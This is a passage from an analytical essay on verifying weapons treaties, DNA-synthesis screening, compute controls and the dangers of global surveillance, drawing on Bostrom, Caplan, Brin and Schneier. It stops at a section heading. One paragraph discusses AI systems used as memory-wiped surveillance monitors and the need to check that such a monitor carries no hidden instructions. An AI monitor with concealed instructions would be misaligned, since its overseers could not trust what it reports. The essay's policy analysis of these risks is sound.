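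Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports Iran's position that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. A deputy foreign minister also suggested that the agency wanted access so it could learn how well American weapons had worked. Iran had been uncooperative for years before the attacks, so these objections don't fully explain its refusal. Still, a government that expects an air raid has a reason to keep inspectors from learning where its uranium is. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and it left the world knowing less about Iran's uranium stock.

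### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members have destroyed about 72,000 tonnes, more than any other treaty has eliminated of any weapon under outside inspection. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

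Undeclared weapons are again the weak point. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it did not declare everything, and government forces used sarin again in 2017. Inspectors got a proper look at what Syria had kept only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities are cooperating, and in August 2026 they and the OPCW destroyed 42 leftover munitions, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

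Britain considers Russia the gravest threat to the convention. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and asks the OPCW to identify those responsible. It also mentions unconfirmed allegations from Sudan. Britain is not neutral toward Russia, but it is accusing a convention member that says it has no chemical weapons left.

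Industry is harder to monitor than stockpiles because many chemicals that could go into a weapon also have ordinary uses. Several thousand plants fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors visit only some of them each year. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but in the convention's first 25 years none did.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

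The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that countries comply. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Other countries had suspicions, but Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

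The first of these objections has some merit. Nuclear accounting works because stored plutonium, unlike bacteria, cannot multiply. An inspector who found every recorded gram of bacteria in place would therefore have learned very little, and biology has no equivalent of the significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material below which a loss hardly matters. Thousands of institutions also do legitimate research with possible military uses. Inspections might still have exposed a programme as large as the Soviet one, with its factories and thousands of staff, but they would be much less likely to find the five people in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario.

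In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an artificial intelligence verification system "that everyone can trust". Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman called the idea brilliant. Software might help analysts compare publications, trade records and satellite images, but it would still need data that governments have so far been unwilling to share. People would also have to visit the sites it flagged.

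The convention's members have been negotiating in a working group on seven topics, including verification. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that the group's August 2026 session made progress on a body to review new science, but that members still disagreed over controls on transfers of materials and technology. Only five days of negotiation remained. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that the session adopted only a brief procedural report, and that officials circulated a seventh revision of the main draft the following week. The group is due to finish in December 2026. Even if it does, it will only have made recommendations to a review conference in 2027, and no inspections will have taken place.

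### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which gives governments a possible chokepoint in biology. A supplier can check whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. By a common estimate, its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity.

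The law is still catching up:

- **United States.** A framework issued in 2024 told researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers who screen. It did not reach privately funded buyers. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. New rules on ordering synthetic DNA eventually followed. They drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, in the words of a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire in November 2026.
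- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would oblige suppliers to screen. Such a proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member governments have agreed on it.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but left suppliers free to ignore it.

Screening that covers 80 per cent of DNA synthesis capacity might stop most plotters who picked a supplier at random, but a plotter who knew which companies screened could order from one that didn't. Screening also works best for organisms already known to be dangerous. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA, so they don't need to place an order. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service than let anybody buy a machine. That would restore some scarcity, though it would be easier to arrange before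 the machines become cheap and common.

### How scarcity decides what monitoring can do

Monitoring a weapon's materials works roughly in proportion to how scarce they are. Plutonium and enriched uranium come from a limited number of plants, and a group that cannot get either has no substitute. Chemical ingredients are more common, and pathogens can be grown from a tiny sample. If nuclear weapons could be built from common materials, inspectors would have nothing scarce to count, so the nuclear record is no evidence that anyone could control such a weapon.

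Some researchers hope to use the scarcity of advanced computer chips in a similar way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to monitor dangerous artificial intelligence work and halt it on demand. Controls on specialized chips would be one of the main tools. Training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of these chips, which makes large projects fairly visible, though the paper acknowledges that this could change. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, but no international inspectorate yet counts chips or checks how their owners use them, as inspectors do with nuclear material.

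Many technologies would need inputs that are easier to get than plutonium but harder to get than glass. An input may be scarce at first and become common later, as equipment gets cheaper and more people learn the technique. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*, Acting US Deputy Assistant Secretary of War Cassandra Simmons-Brown said at a 2026 conference that advanced AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were rapidly lowering the barriers to chemical weapons. She gave no measure of how far the barriers had fallen. If she is right, monitoring ingredients and equipment will achieve less each year.

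A temporary chokepoint can still be very valuable, especially if society uses the time to develop something to replace it. Suppose that a weapon brings a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and that monitoring a scarce input cuts this to 0.01 per cent for 20 years, after which the input becomes widely available. Over 50 years, monitoring reduces the total risk from about 39 per cent to about 26 per cent. If a complete defence, such as a vaccine against the weapon, becomes available after 25 years, monitoring reduces the total from about 22 per cent to about 5 per cent, because only five years remain at the 1 per cent risk.

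### States that will not or cannot take part

Watching people everywhere would require far more cooperation than watching material. In the earlier bio-doom example, even a flawless system could leave at most about 10,000 people unwatched. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, only Tuvalu and Nauru have populations close to that small, so nearly every member would have to take part. If each of the 193 had an independent 99 per cent chance of policing its people well enough for as long as the danger lasted, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 14 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that none failed, each would need to be about 99.995 per cent reliable.

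An unpoliced country is less dangerous to the rest of the world if people there can easily build nuclear weapons than if they can easily make pandemic pathogens. A bomb built there can destroy a local city, but someone has to carry it abroad to destroy one elsewhere, and neighbours can guard their borders, whereas a few infected travellers are enough to spread a pandemic.

Bostrom's answer is global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. States might create it by agreement, or a dominant power might impose it. He writes that even people who value living in a sovereign state could reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. This is probably true of many people if they are sure of the alternative, but governments would have to act while the danger was still in dispute.

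The closest historical test of whether states would agree to such monitoring came in 1946. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapon could do, and many of the scientists who built it favoured international control. The Soviet Union refused to submit to inspection and punishment while the Americans kept their bombs, and it tested its own in 1949. Bostrom's system would go further than the 1946 plan, which covered mines and factories, by putting a recorder on every citizen.

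Nuclear safeguards reach nearly every country, but the most powerful ones accept far less inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors check only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities offered by the governments of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly half the world's people live in these eight countries and North Korea. The exemptions have done limited harm to nuclear safeguards, whose main purpose is to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Similar exemptions would make a system useless if it were meant to stop individuals from causing a catastrophe with easily built biological weapons.

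Forced inspection and disarmament have a mixed record too. They worked in Iraq after 1991, when the defeated government had to let inspectors destroy its weapons programmes, though it obstructed them for years. But in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded because they mistakenly believed that Iraq still had such weapons. Inspectors had returned a few months earlier and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and American investigators confirmed after the invasion that there were no stockpiles. The war killed well over 100,000 people. In Iran, attacks destroyed nuclear plants but ended inspection of the most important material. Nobody has tried to disarm North Korea by force since it acquired the bomb, and any country that tried to impose surveillance on Russia or China would face far larger arsenals.

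North Korea also shows that refusing foreign inspection is different from failing to police citizens. Its government probably watches its people as closely as any in the world, so a private plotter there might have very little chance. But other states cannot confirm this or stop the government from making the weapon itself. By contrast, the government of a country in civil war might gladly sign any agreement, but it cannot monitor territory it does not control. A foreign power that offered to do so instead would have to occupy the country.

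A scarce input also makes it easier to deal with states that don't participate, because other countries can refuse to supply it. Since the 1970s, groups of exporting countries have agreed on lists of nuclear materials and equipment that they will sell only under safeguards. These lists slowed several weapons programmes, even in countries that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a weapon needed only what every country already had, exporters would have nothing to withhold, and other countries could only persuade the state, occupy it or live with the risk.

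## How those who watch have used their power

A system that could stop anyone in any country from building a weapon could also stop people from organizing a strike, a rival party or a revolution. The watchers could therefore cause a catastrophe themselves by misusing it. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia caused the deaths of roughly a fifth to a quarter of its people through murder, forced labour and starvation. A world government that caused the deaths of the same share of its people would pass Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent without any new weapon.

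Individual officers could be dangerous too. On the earlier assumptions, about 40 of the Panopticon's 40 million officers would belong to the apocalyptic residual. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, searched the bureau's own case files for his name to see whether he was suspected. An officer planning an attack could do the same, and would also know which alarms his colleagues tended to ignore.

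### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez to explain the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", a surveillance system built in advance but left mostly switched off. In 2013 Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years. But the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and some later government might use them against the public out of malice, panic or misplaced confidence in its own judgement.

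In the 1930s, Dutch officials built an unusually thorough population register that included people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the register to find Jews, which its designers had not intended. They murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, so the register explains only part of it.

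Control can also change hands quickly. Bostrom mentions in a note that the plotters in the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup collapsed within days. Plotters who seized a working Panopticon might be much harder to remove, because they could watch everyone trying to remove them.

Bostrom replies that a risky project does not necessarily increase the total risk of tyranny, because a society that builds a careful system in calm times may avoid building a worse one in a crisis. Suppose the careful system has a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny and a system built in panic has a 30 per cent chance. Building the careful system reduces the total risk if there is more than a one-in-six chance that a crisis would otherwise lead to the panicked one, and if the careful system would replace it.

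American history gives this second condition mixed support. In 1978, a fairly calm time, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a careful law that required a special court to approve wiretaps on people in the United States for intelligence purposes. In October 2001, weeks after the September attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some communications without the court's approval. The law's safeguards did not prevent this crisis programme, but they gave opponents a clear rule to cite once *The New York Times* revealed it in 2005. The government brought the programme under the court's authority in 2007.

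### How long a tyranny could last

Past tyrannies have ended, but the economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether a future one might not. In highlights from the chapter, published on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

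Caplan thought that two weaknesses had helped to end these regimes. New leaders often lacked their predecessors' faith, and richer, freer countries showed both leaders and citizens that another system worked better. A world government would have no foreign rivals for people to compare it with. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that turning to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could bring about the greater danger of totalitarianism.

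80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers such a regime hard to establish, because it would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Bostrom's two remedies would accomplish a good part of this before a tyrant took power. Strong global governance would remove much of the outside competition, and universal surveillance would make internal resistance far more difficult. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way.

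Political change might still end such a regime, since its leaders would grow old and their successors might want something different, but this is far from certain. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, even with a much richer and freer country next door.

### The case for tyranny and the case against it

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reaches a conclusion close to Bostrom's from a position much more hostile to government. He expects technologies to keep getting more powerful and cheaper to use until one person can destroy everything, and he expects that someone will. He considers this one of the few good arguments against libertarianism.

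Huemer argues that freedom used to be worth some extra crime because individual criminals could do only limited damage. Only governments could kill more than a few thousand people. If individuals gain that ability, he doubts that restricting particular technologies or building defences would be enough. The other response he sees is constant monitoring of everyone, so that other people could step in when somebody began an attack. He adds that government officials especially should be monitored, and he asks readers for a better alternative.

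Huemer's title exaggerates what he defends. He says there is no interesting argument for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government, only for "a pretty intrusive state". But he does not explain how a state that could see everything would remain so restrained. When a reader objected that the state itself had been the best tool for ruining whole peoples, he agreed, but answered that this still left the problem of dangerous individuals. He was right, but the objection means that anyone proposing a remedy for that problem has to count the deaths the remedy might cause.

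In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok argued that a government charged with preventing catastrophe for ever would have to stay in power for ever. This would give it reasons to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups and hold back any technology that might strengthen its rivals. It would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself. He guessed that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent such a government, so killing its opponents could be a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom described.

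The last step of this argument is weak, because governments rarely kill most of the people who resent them. East Germany ruled millions of unwilling citizens for 40 years, mainly through fear, and killed hundreds of people at its borders. Some readers made a similar point in reply to Tabarrok, and one suggested that a state with overwhelmingly powerful technology would not need to execute dissenters, because they could not threaten it. If that is right, mass killing is less likely but permanent rule is more likely.

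Another reader objected that a government might need unusual powers only until better defences existed. Tabarrok answered that this works only if society has a reliable way of taking the powers back. He also pointed out that a government with the power to solve a problem may not solve it. Nearly every country subsidizes farming wastefully, for example, because a small group gains a lot and everyone else loses a little. A surveillance state might likewise favour its best-organized supporters. These are good reasons to doubt that a world government would stick to its original purpose, though they do not show how often it would become murderous.

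### Misuse in American agencies

Democracies have courts, newspapers and elections to restrain officials, so they probably control surveillance better than most of the world could. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO. They first targeted the Communist Party, then the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights and Black nationalist organizations, and opponents of the Vietnam War. A Senate committee under Frank Church reported in 1976 that the bureau had approved 2,370 actions. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and encouraged violence between gangs. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

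The targets included violent groups as well as peaceful ones, and officials believed they were protecting the country. The Church committee called the result "a sophisticated vigilante operation". A system like Bostrom's could be misused in the same way, because it would be justified by the need to prevent violence but would leave officials to decide who might become violent.

The public first learned of COINTELPRO because burglars broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and sent the files to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programmes the next month, after 15 years in which no court or committee had stopped them. Such a burglary would be almost impossible under the High-tech Panopticon, because the burglars' own tags would record them planning it.

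Individual employees also misuse surveillance for private reasons. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003. Several involved spying on partners or former partners. One employee had listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years before a woman he was sleeping with became suspicious. If the NSA has about 35,000 employees, a common outside estimate, the same rate among 40 million officers would mean roughly 1,300 confirmed cases a year. The total would be higher, because some offenders would never be caught. Most of these crimes would seriously harm the victims but wouldn't threaten civilization.

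Errors and lax practices can affect many more people. In an opinion released in 2023, the surveillance court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of data collected under Section 702, the programme that targets foreigners abroad. They included searches for people arrested during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, people suspected of taking part in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI said many occurred because staff misunderstood the rules, and it tightened its training and controls.

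Oversight did some good in this case. The system kept a record of each search, lawyers checked samples, and a court could demand changes. But oversight needs people to carry it out, and the board that reviewed Section 702 had only one member left by 2026. Nobody can count the officials who were never caught, just as nobody can count the plotters who escape a screening system.

### Spyware and automated surveillance in democracies

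*Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* reviewed artificial-intelligence surveillance in several countries, and *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) stresses that such practices also occur in states usually classed as liberal democracies. Recent cases bear this out:

- **Italy.** In January 2025, WhatsApp said that spyware made by the company Paragon had targeted about 90 people, including journalists and activists. In June an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the intelligence services had used it, with legal approval, on people who rescue migrants at sea. It found no evidence that they had spied on a newspaper editor who had received a warning. Researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto then found traces of the spyware on the phone of one of his colleagues.
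- **New Orleans.** In May 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the city's police had spent two years receiving automatic face recognition alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. A city law of 2022 allowed face recognition only in searches for particular suspects in violent crimes.
- **Number-plate cameras.** In November 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported on millions of police searches of a national camera network run by the company Flock Safety. More than 50 American agencies had run searches connected with protests.

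In these cases, police and intelligence services found new uses for equipment after acquiring it, and sometimes ignored the rules for its use. None of the cases amounts to tyranny, and some of the searches may have concerned real crimes. The cases came to light because companies, reporters and campaigners were free to investigate.

*Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* recommends technical standards for privacy and explainability, and tools that citizens could use to resist surveillance. But a method that reliably hid a dissident from cameras would also hide someone planning an attack, so these tools could make it harder to prevent the misuse of easily built weapons.

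Damage from surveillance may also build up gradually. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) includes mass surveillance and loss of trust in institutions among harms that could interact over time until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper describes how such a collapse could happen but does not estimate its probability. If this argument is right, people who look only for a sudden seizure of power will miss part of the danger.

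### Whether being watched changes behaviour

People may also avoid lawful activities because they expect to be watched, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA began. Monthly views had been rising and stood at about three million just before the disclosures. Within two months they had fallen to about 2.2 million. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable fall.

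That comparison makes a general loss of interest in Wikipedia an unlikely explanation. But Penney had only totals for each article, so he could not tell who had stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 probably increased readership of articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

Other researchers have found smaller or more limited effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's search statistics from several countries and asked people to rate how likely each search term was to get them into trouble with the American government. Searches for the riskier terms fell by only a few per cent after the disclosures. In an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), 255 people saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes, some of them after a reminder that the government might be monitoring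 them. The reminder made only some participants, especially those who considered surveillance justified, less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them. Participants only reported what they would do, and they received at most one reminder, which is very different from being watched for years.

The Stasi's surveillance was much more intense. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared East German areas on either side of administrative borders where the density of informers differed. After reunification, people in areas with more informers trusted one another and institutions less, and they earned less. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of regions, because neighbouring areas were otherwise similar. But Stasi informers were often colleagues and friends, so surveillance by machines might do less damage to friendships.

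Lost trust could also weaken prevention. Many lone attackers tell somebody what they intend, and police often depend on that person to report it. An attacker who expects to be overheard may tell nobody, and a friend who fears the police may keep quiet. Only a Panopticon that heard everything could do without these reports. Scientists might also avoid reading about dangerous organisms, even when trying to develop a vaccine.

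None of these studies measures what would happen if everybody wore a recorder for life. People might become extremely cautious, or they might stop noticing the recorder after a few weeks.

### What structured transparency can guarantee

Structured transparency is the main technical response to the misuse of surveillance. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues described its parts in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system should be able to process data without showing them to the people who run it, and its output should not let anyone work out the rest of the data. Outsiders should be able to check that the data are genuine and that the computer ran the agreed program. The system also has to control who may change the rules.

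Mathematics can enforce part of this. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a secret key among several people so that any three of them, for example, can recover it but any two learn nothing. The method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Each person receives one point on a secret curve, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Through any two of the points run parabolas that cross the axis at every possible height. (The practical version does the same with whole numbers that wrap round after a large prime.)

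Suppose that five people hold shares, each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being out of reach in an emergency. The rule about how many must consent then has the following results:

| Consent needed from | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | practically zero |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
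| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five to consent works well in this example, and far better than trusting one official. Its failure rate in emergencies would also meet the earlier easy-nukes standard of one miss in 80, though not the bio-doom standard of one in 800,000. However, the calculation assumes that the five decide independently, and they may fail together if one president appoints them all or an attack frightens them all. Cryptography can ensure that three people consent, but not that they are free to refuse.

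Redaction protects people less than it seems to, because blurring a face does not hide where a person sleeps and works. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied phone records of 1.5 million people with the names removed. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Redaction would keep an officer from casually recognizing a neighbour, but a determined government could still identify people from their movements.

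Encrypted computation offers stronger protection, because a computer can process encrypted data without anyone seeing them. It is much slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious problem when the data are continuous video from eight billion people. It also doesn't limit what the people running the system search for, so they could use it to look for union meetings as well as bomb-making.

Publishing the program would normally let citizens check what it looks for. Publication might be impossible in the easy-nukes case, because a full description of the forbidden arrangement would tell attackers how to build the bomb. Software can prove that the same secret program is used on everyone, but the public would still have to trust inspectors who had read it.

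*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes a narrower system that avoids many of these difficulties. It would monitor only the highest-risk computer chips and leave the vast majority of computers alone. The chips would disclose only the facts needed to assess an artificial intelligence system, perhaps using a sealed part of the processor that the owner cannot tamper with. However, this approach relies on chips being a chokepoint, and the easy nukes scenario has no chokepoint.

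*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests in a single sentence that surveillance could protect privacy by "using AIs as monitors and wiping their memories". An AI monitor might watch a home, report only signs of a catastrophic attack, and forget everything else. This would be an improvement on a human officer, who cannot forget on command and might gossip or blackmail. But somebody would have to verify that the monitor had no hidden instructions, that the wiping worked, and that no other copy of the recording survived.

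Wiping a monitor's memory also has drawbacks. A nightly wipe might suit easy nukes, where the whole attack could take an hour. But a bio-doom team works for a year, and a monitor might detect its plan only by connecting many ordinary-looking acts. A monitor that kept records longer would catch more plots, but it would also leave more records for a future government to seize. Wiping would also destroy the evidence auditors need to find out what the monitor had missed.

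The same research agenda warns that centralized control over computing power carries a major risk of authoritarianism. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists protocols that need several parties' consent and attempts to teach AI systems shared values among the possible safeguards to research. With any of these, institutions would still have to decide who holds the keys, who replaces the keyholders and what happens when they disagree.

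### Comparing the two risks

Bostrom says that even if surveillance made tyranny somewhat more likely, the protection might be worth it. A simple inequality shows what this would require. Suppose that a surveillance system lowers the chance of devastation by *d* percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *t* points, and that permanent tyranny would be *k* times as bad as devastation. Leaving all other costs and benefits aside, the system is worth having only if:

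*d* > *kt*

If a worldwide system doubled the risk of tyranny from Caplan's 5 per cent to 10 per cent, and tyranny and devastation were equally bad, the system would have to cut the risk of devastation by more than five points to be worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, stopping 99 per cent of attempts roughly halved the risk from an unknown Type-1 weapon. A system that did this would be worthwhile only if that risk started above 10 per cent. A nearly perfect system would be worthwhile if the risk started a little over 5 per cent. If tyranny were twice as bad as devastation, both thresholds would double.

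The value of *k* depends on the weapon. Huemer calculates that if humanity lasts another million years, about 100 trillion people could live in the future, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. That is a strong reason to prevent extinction, but permanent tyranny would blight the same future, so the 100 trillion counts on both sides of the comparison. For easy nukes, *k* could well be above one, because survivors might recover from the loss of 400 cities but nobody, by definition, recovers from a permanent tyranny. For a pandemic that killed everybody, *k* would probably be below one, unless life under the tyranny was worse than no life at all.

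Nobody knows *d*, because nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible or how well the system would detect it. The evidence for *t* is little better. Caplan's figure is a guess, and past totalitarian governments all had foreign rivals and lacked machines that could watch everyone. In America and Europe, agencies that outsiders could still expose committed the recorded abuses. If Bostrom is right that a system built in calm times might prevent a worse one, *t* could be negative, and surveillance would then reduce both risks.

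## Whether openness to everyone would work better than state surveillance

The FBI was able to keep COINTELPRO secret for 15 years because outsiders could not see its files. Under David Brin's reciprocal transparency, citizens could watch the bureau as closely as it watched them, which might prevent many of the abuses that make state surveillance dangerous. Brin has said much less about whether citizens could also stop someone from building a bomb at home.

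### Brin's case for letting everyone watch

Brin thinks somebody will inevitably collect nearly all information about us. Cameras keep getting smaller, cheaper and more numerous. According to *Nowhere to Hide?*, Reason's review of his book, the only open questions are who gets the data and how they use it. Brin does not expect privacy laws to keep the data from officials. His *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008) argues that elites write those laws, and he challenges his critics to name one elite that ever let itself be blinded.

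He also thinks openness protects privacy, and compares society to a restaurant. Diners could listen to the next table but rarely do, because other people would notice and think them rude. If paper screens separated the tables, a snoop could put his ear to the paper unseen.

*In the struggle for freedom of information, technology, not politics* (Brin, 2016) gives Estonia as an example of Brin's open city. A single Estonian database handles citizens' health, income, insurance and benefits, and citizens can check who has looked at their records. But they can't read one another's files, so the example doesn't show what happens when everyone can watch everyone.

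As prices fall, cameras will probably become common in streets, shops and pockets. But prevention would also require a camera covering every kitchen and owners who share the pictures. Falling prices do not guarantee either, so a government would have to require both.

That government might act only after a disaster, when people are least likely to insist on monitoring those who monitor them. *David Brin's transparency page* reproduces a passage from his 1998 book in which he imagined terrorists toppling both World Trade Center towers or destroying a city with a plague. He predicted that the FBI would then ask for new powers.

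### "Small kills all"

Brin calls the problem of easily built weapons "small kills all", meaning technology that lets a small group do massive damage to society. In the seminar *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, he attributed the case for central control to Chinese intellectuals, who say that only a society run from the top can catch the anomalies that would kill everyone. He replied that such societies are stable but always "stupid". He argued that progress comes from people correcting one another and that 90 per cent of error detection works this way, though the seminar summary gives no source for that figure. In Switch's *An Interview with David Brin* (1999), he said that rulers who ignore criticism blunder into wars they will lose.

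The slides for Brin's *Third Millennium Problem-Solving* (2008) apply this idea to biological, chemical and nanotechnological weapons. He predicted that "almost any angry person in 2025" might be able to create tailored pathogens, but that year passed without any known case. His main remedies were to raise "citizen omni-awareness" and to combat nihilism. He was optimistic because he thought people who plan harm all have "a fatal allergy to light". He also listed a massive increase in surveillance as a possible specific measure, but with a question mark.

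Past failures of prevention partly support his view. If the public had known that police were leaving the samples from Aum's building untested, a journalist or a chemist might have insisted on a test. Open files might also have helped the San Diego landlord who rented rooms to two of the September 11 hijackers, but the hijackers could have read them too and fled.

But most of Brin's examples concern leaders who make bad decisions, and criticism corrects those only after somebody notices the mistake. Science and markets can learn this way because a wrong theory or a bad product rarely kills everyone. In bio-doom, the first undetected plot could leave nobody to learn from it. A centralized state might make stupid decisions about economics and war and still be good at finding laboratories.

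Brin's other argument is about coping when prevention fails. In *Forgetting our American Tradition*, he writes that anticipation always fails sooner or later and that ordinary citizens took all the effective actions on 11 September. Brin (2013) gives the example of United Airlines Flight 93, whose passengers learned by telephone what had happened to other planes and then attacked the hijackers, about half an hour after the hijacking began. Everyone on board died, but the plane did not reach its target.

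*An Interview with David Brin on Resiliency* (Denning, 2019) distinguishes anticipating dangers from being resilient when they arrive. Flight 93 is evidence for resilience, which limits the damage from an attack already under way. Openness could do the same in a pandemic. *Enlightened surveillance* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2013) lists tracking epidemics as they emerge among the benefits of a transparent society. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak detected 12 days earlier would be one-sixteenth the size. Openness would offer no comparable help to a city after a nuclear explosion.

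### Schneier's objection about power

Bruce Schneier rejected Brin's proposal in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) because equal access to information does not make people equally powerful. If a police officer demands your identification, he can use it to search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watchlist. Seeing his identification gives you no comparable power over him. Schneier compared the power a person already has to an exponent applied to the information they gain. Suppose a citizen's exponent is 1, an officer's is 3, and both go from two units of information to four. The citizen's power rises from 2 to 4, and the officer's from 8 to 64.

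Schneier wanted cameras pointed at officials. He described the case of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested over a shooting in New York, who secretly recorded his interrogation on a music player. The detective had denied under oath that he questioned Crespo, and prosecutors charged the detective with perjury. They also offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15.

Brin answered that secrecy also magnifies differences in power, since powerful people can do more with secrets than weak people can. Open societies deal with unequal power by setting elites against one another, such as unions against managers and regulators against companies, and citizens can pool their power in campaign groups. He asked who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite if only the powerful had to be open, and suspected that elites would. He also claimed that judges throw out the charges every time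 police arrest someone for recording them, but did not say how many such cases there had been.

Readers continued the argument under *Privacy and Power*, Schneier's own posting of the essay. One pointed out that in Brin's society you could see every search the officer had made about you. Another replied that officers could keep a secret list on paper, and that a government trustworthy enough to reveal everything could also be trusted to protect privacy. The first reader answered that a paper list stays small because few people can share it or keep it up to date.

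Brin's and Schneier's proposals would both have exposed the detective, but only Brin's could expose a private plotter, because Schneier's openness applies only to people with official power. Schneier's proposal would therefore add almost nothing to *r*, the interception probability. Society could also combine state surveillance of everyone with open control rooms, where the public could watch the officials. That would keep Schneier's check on the police, but it would work only if the public could remove officials who abused their position.

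### Neighbours who police dangerous technology

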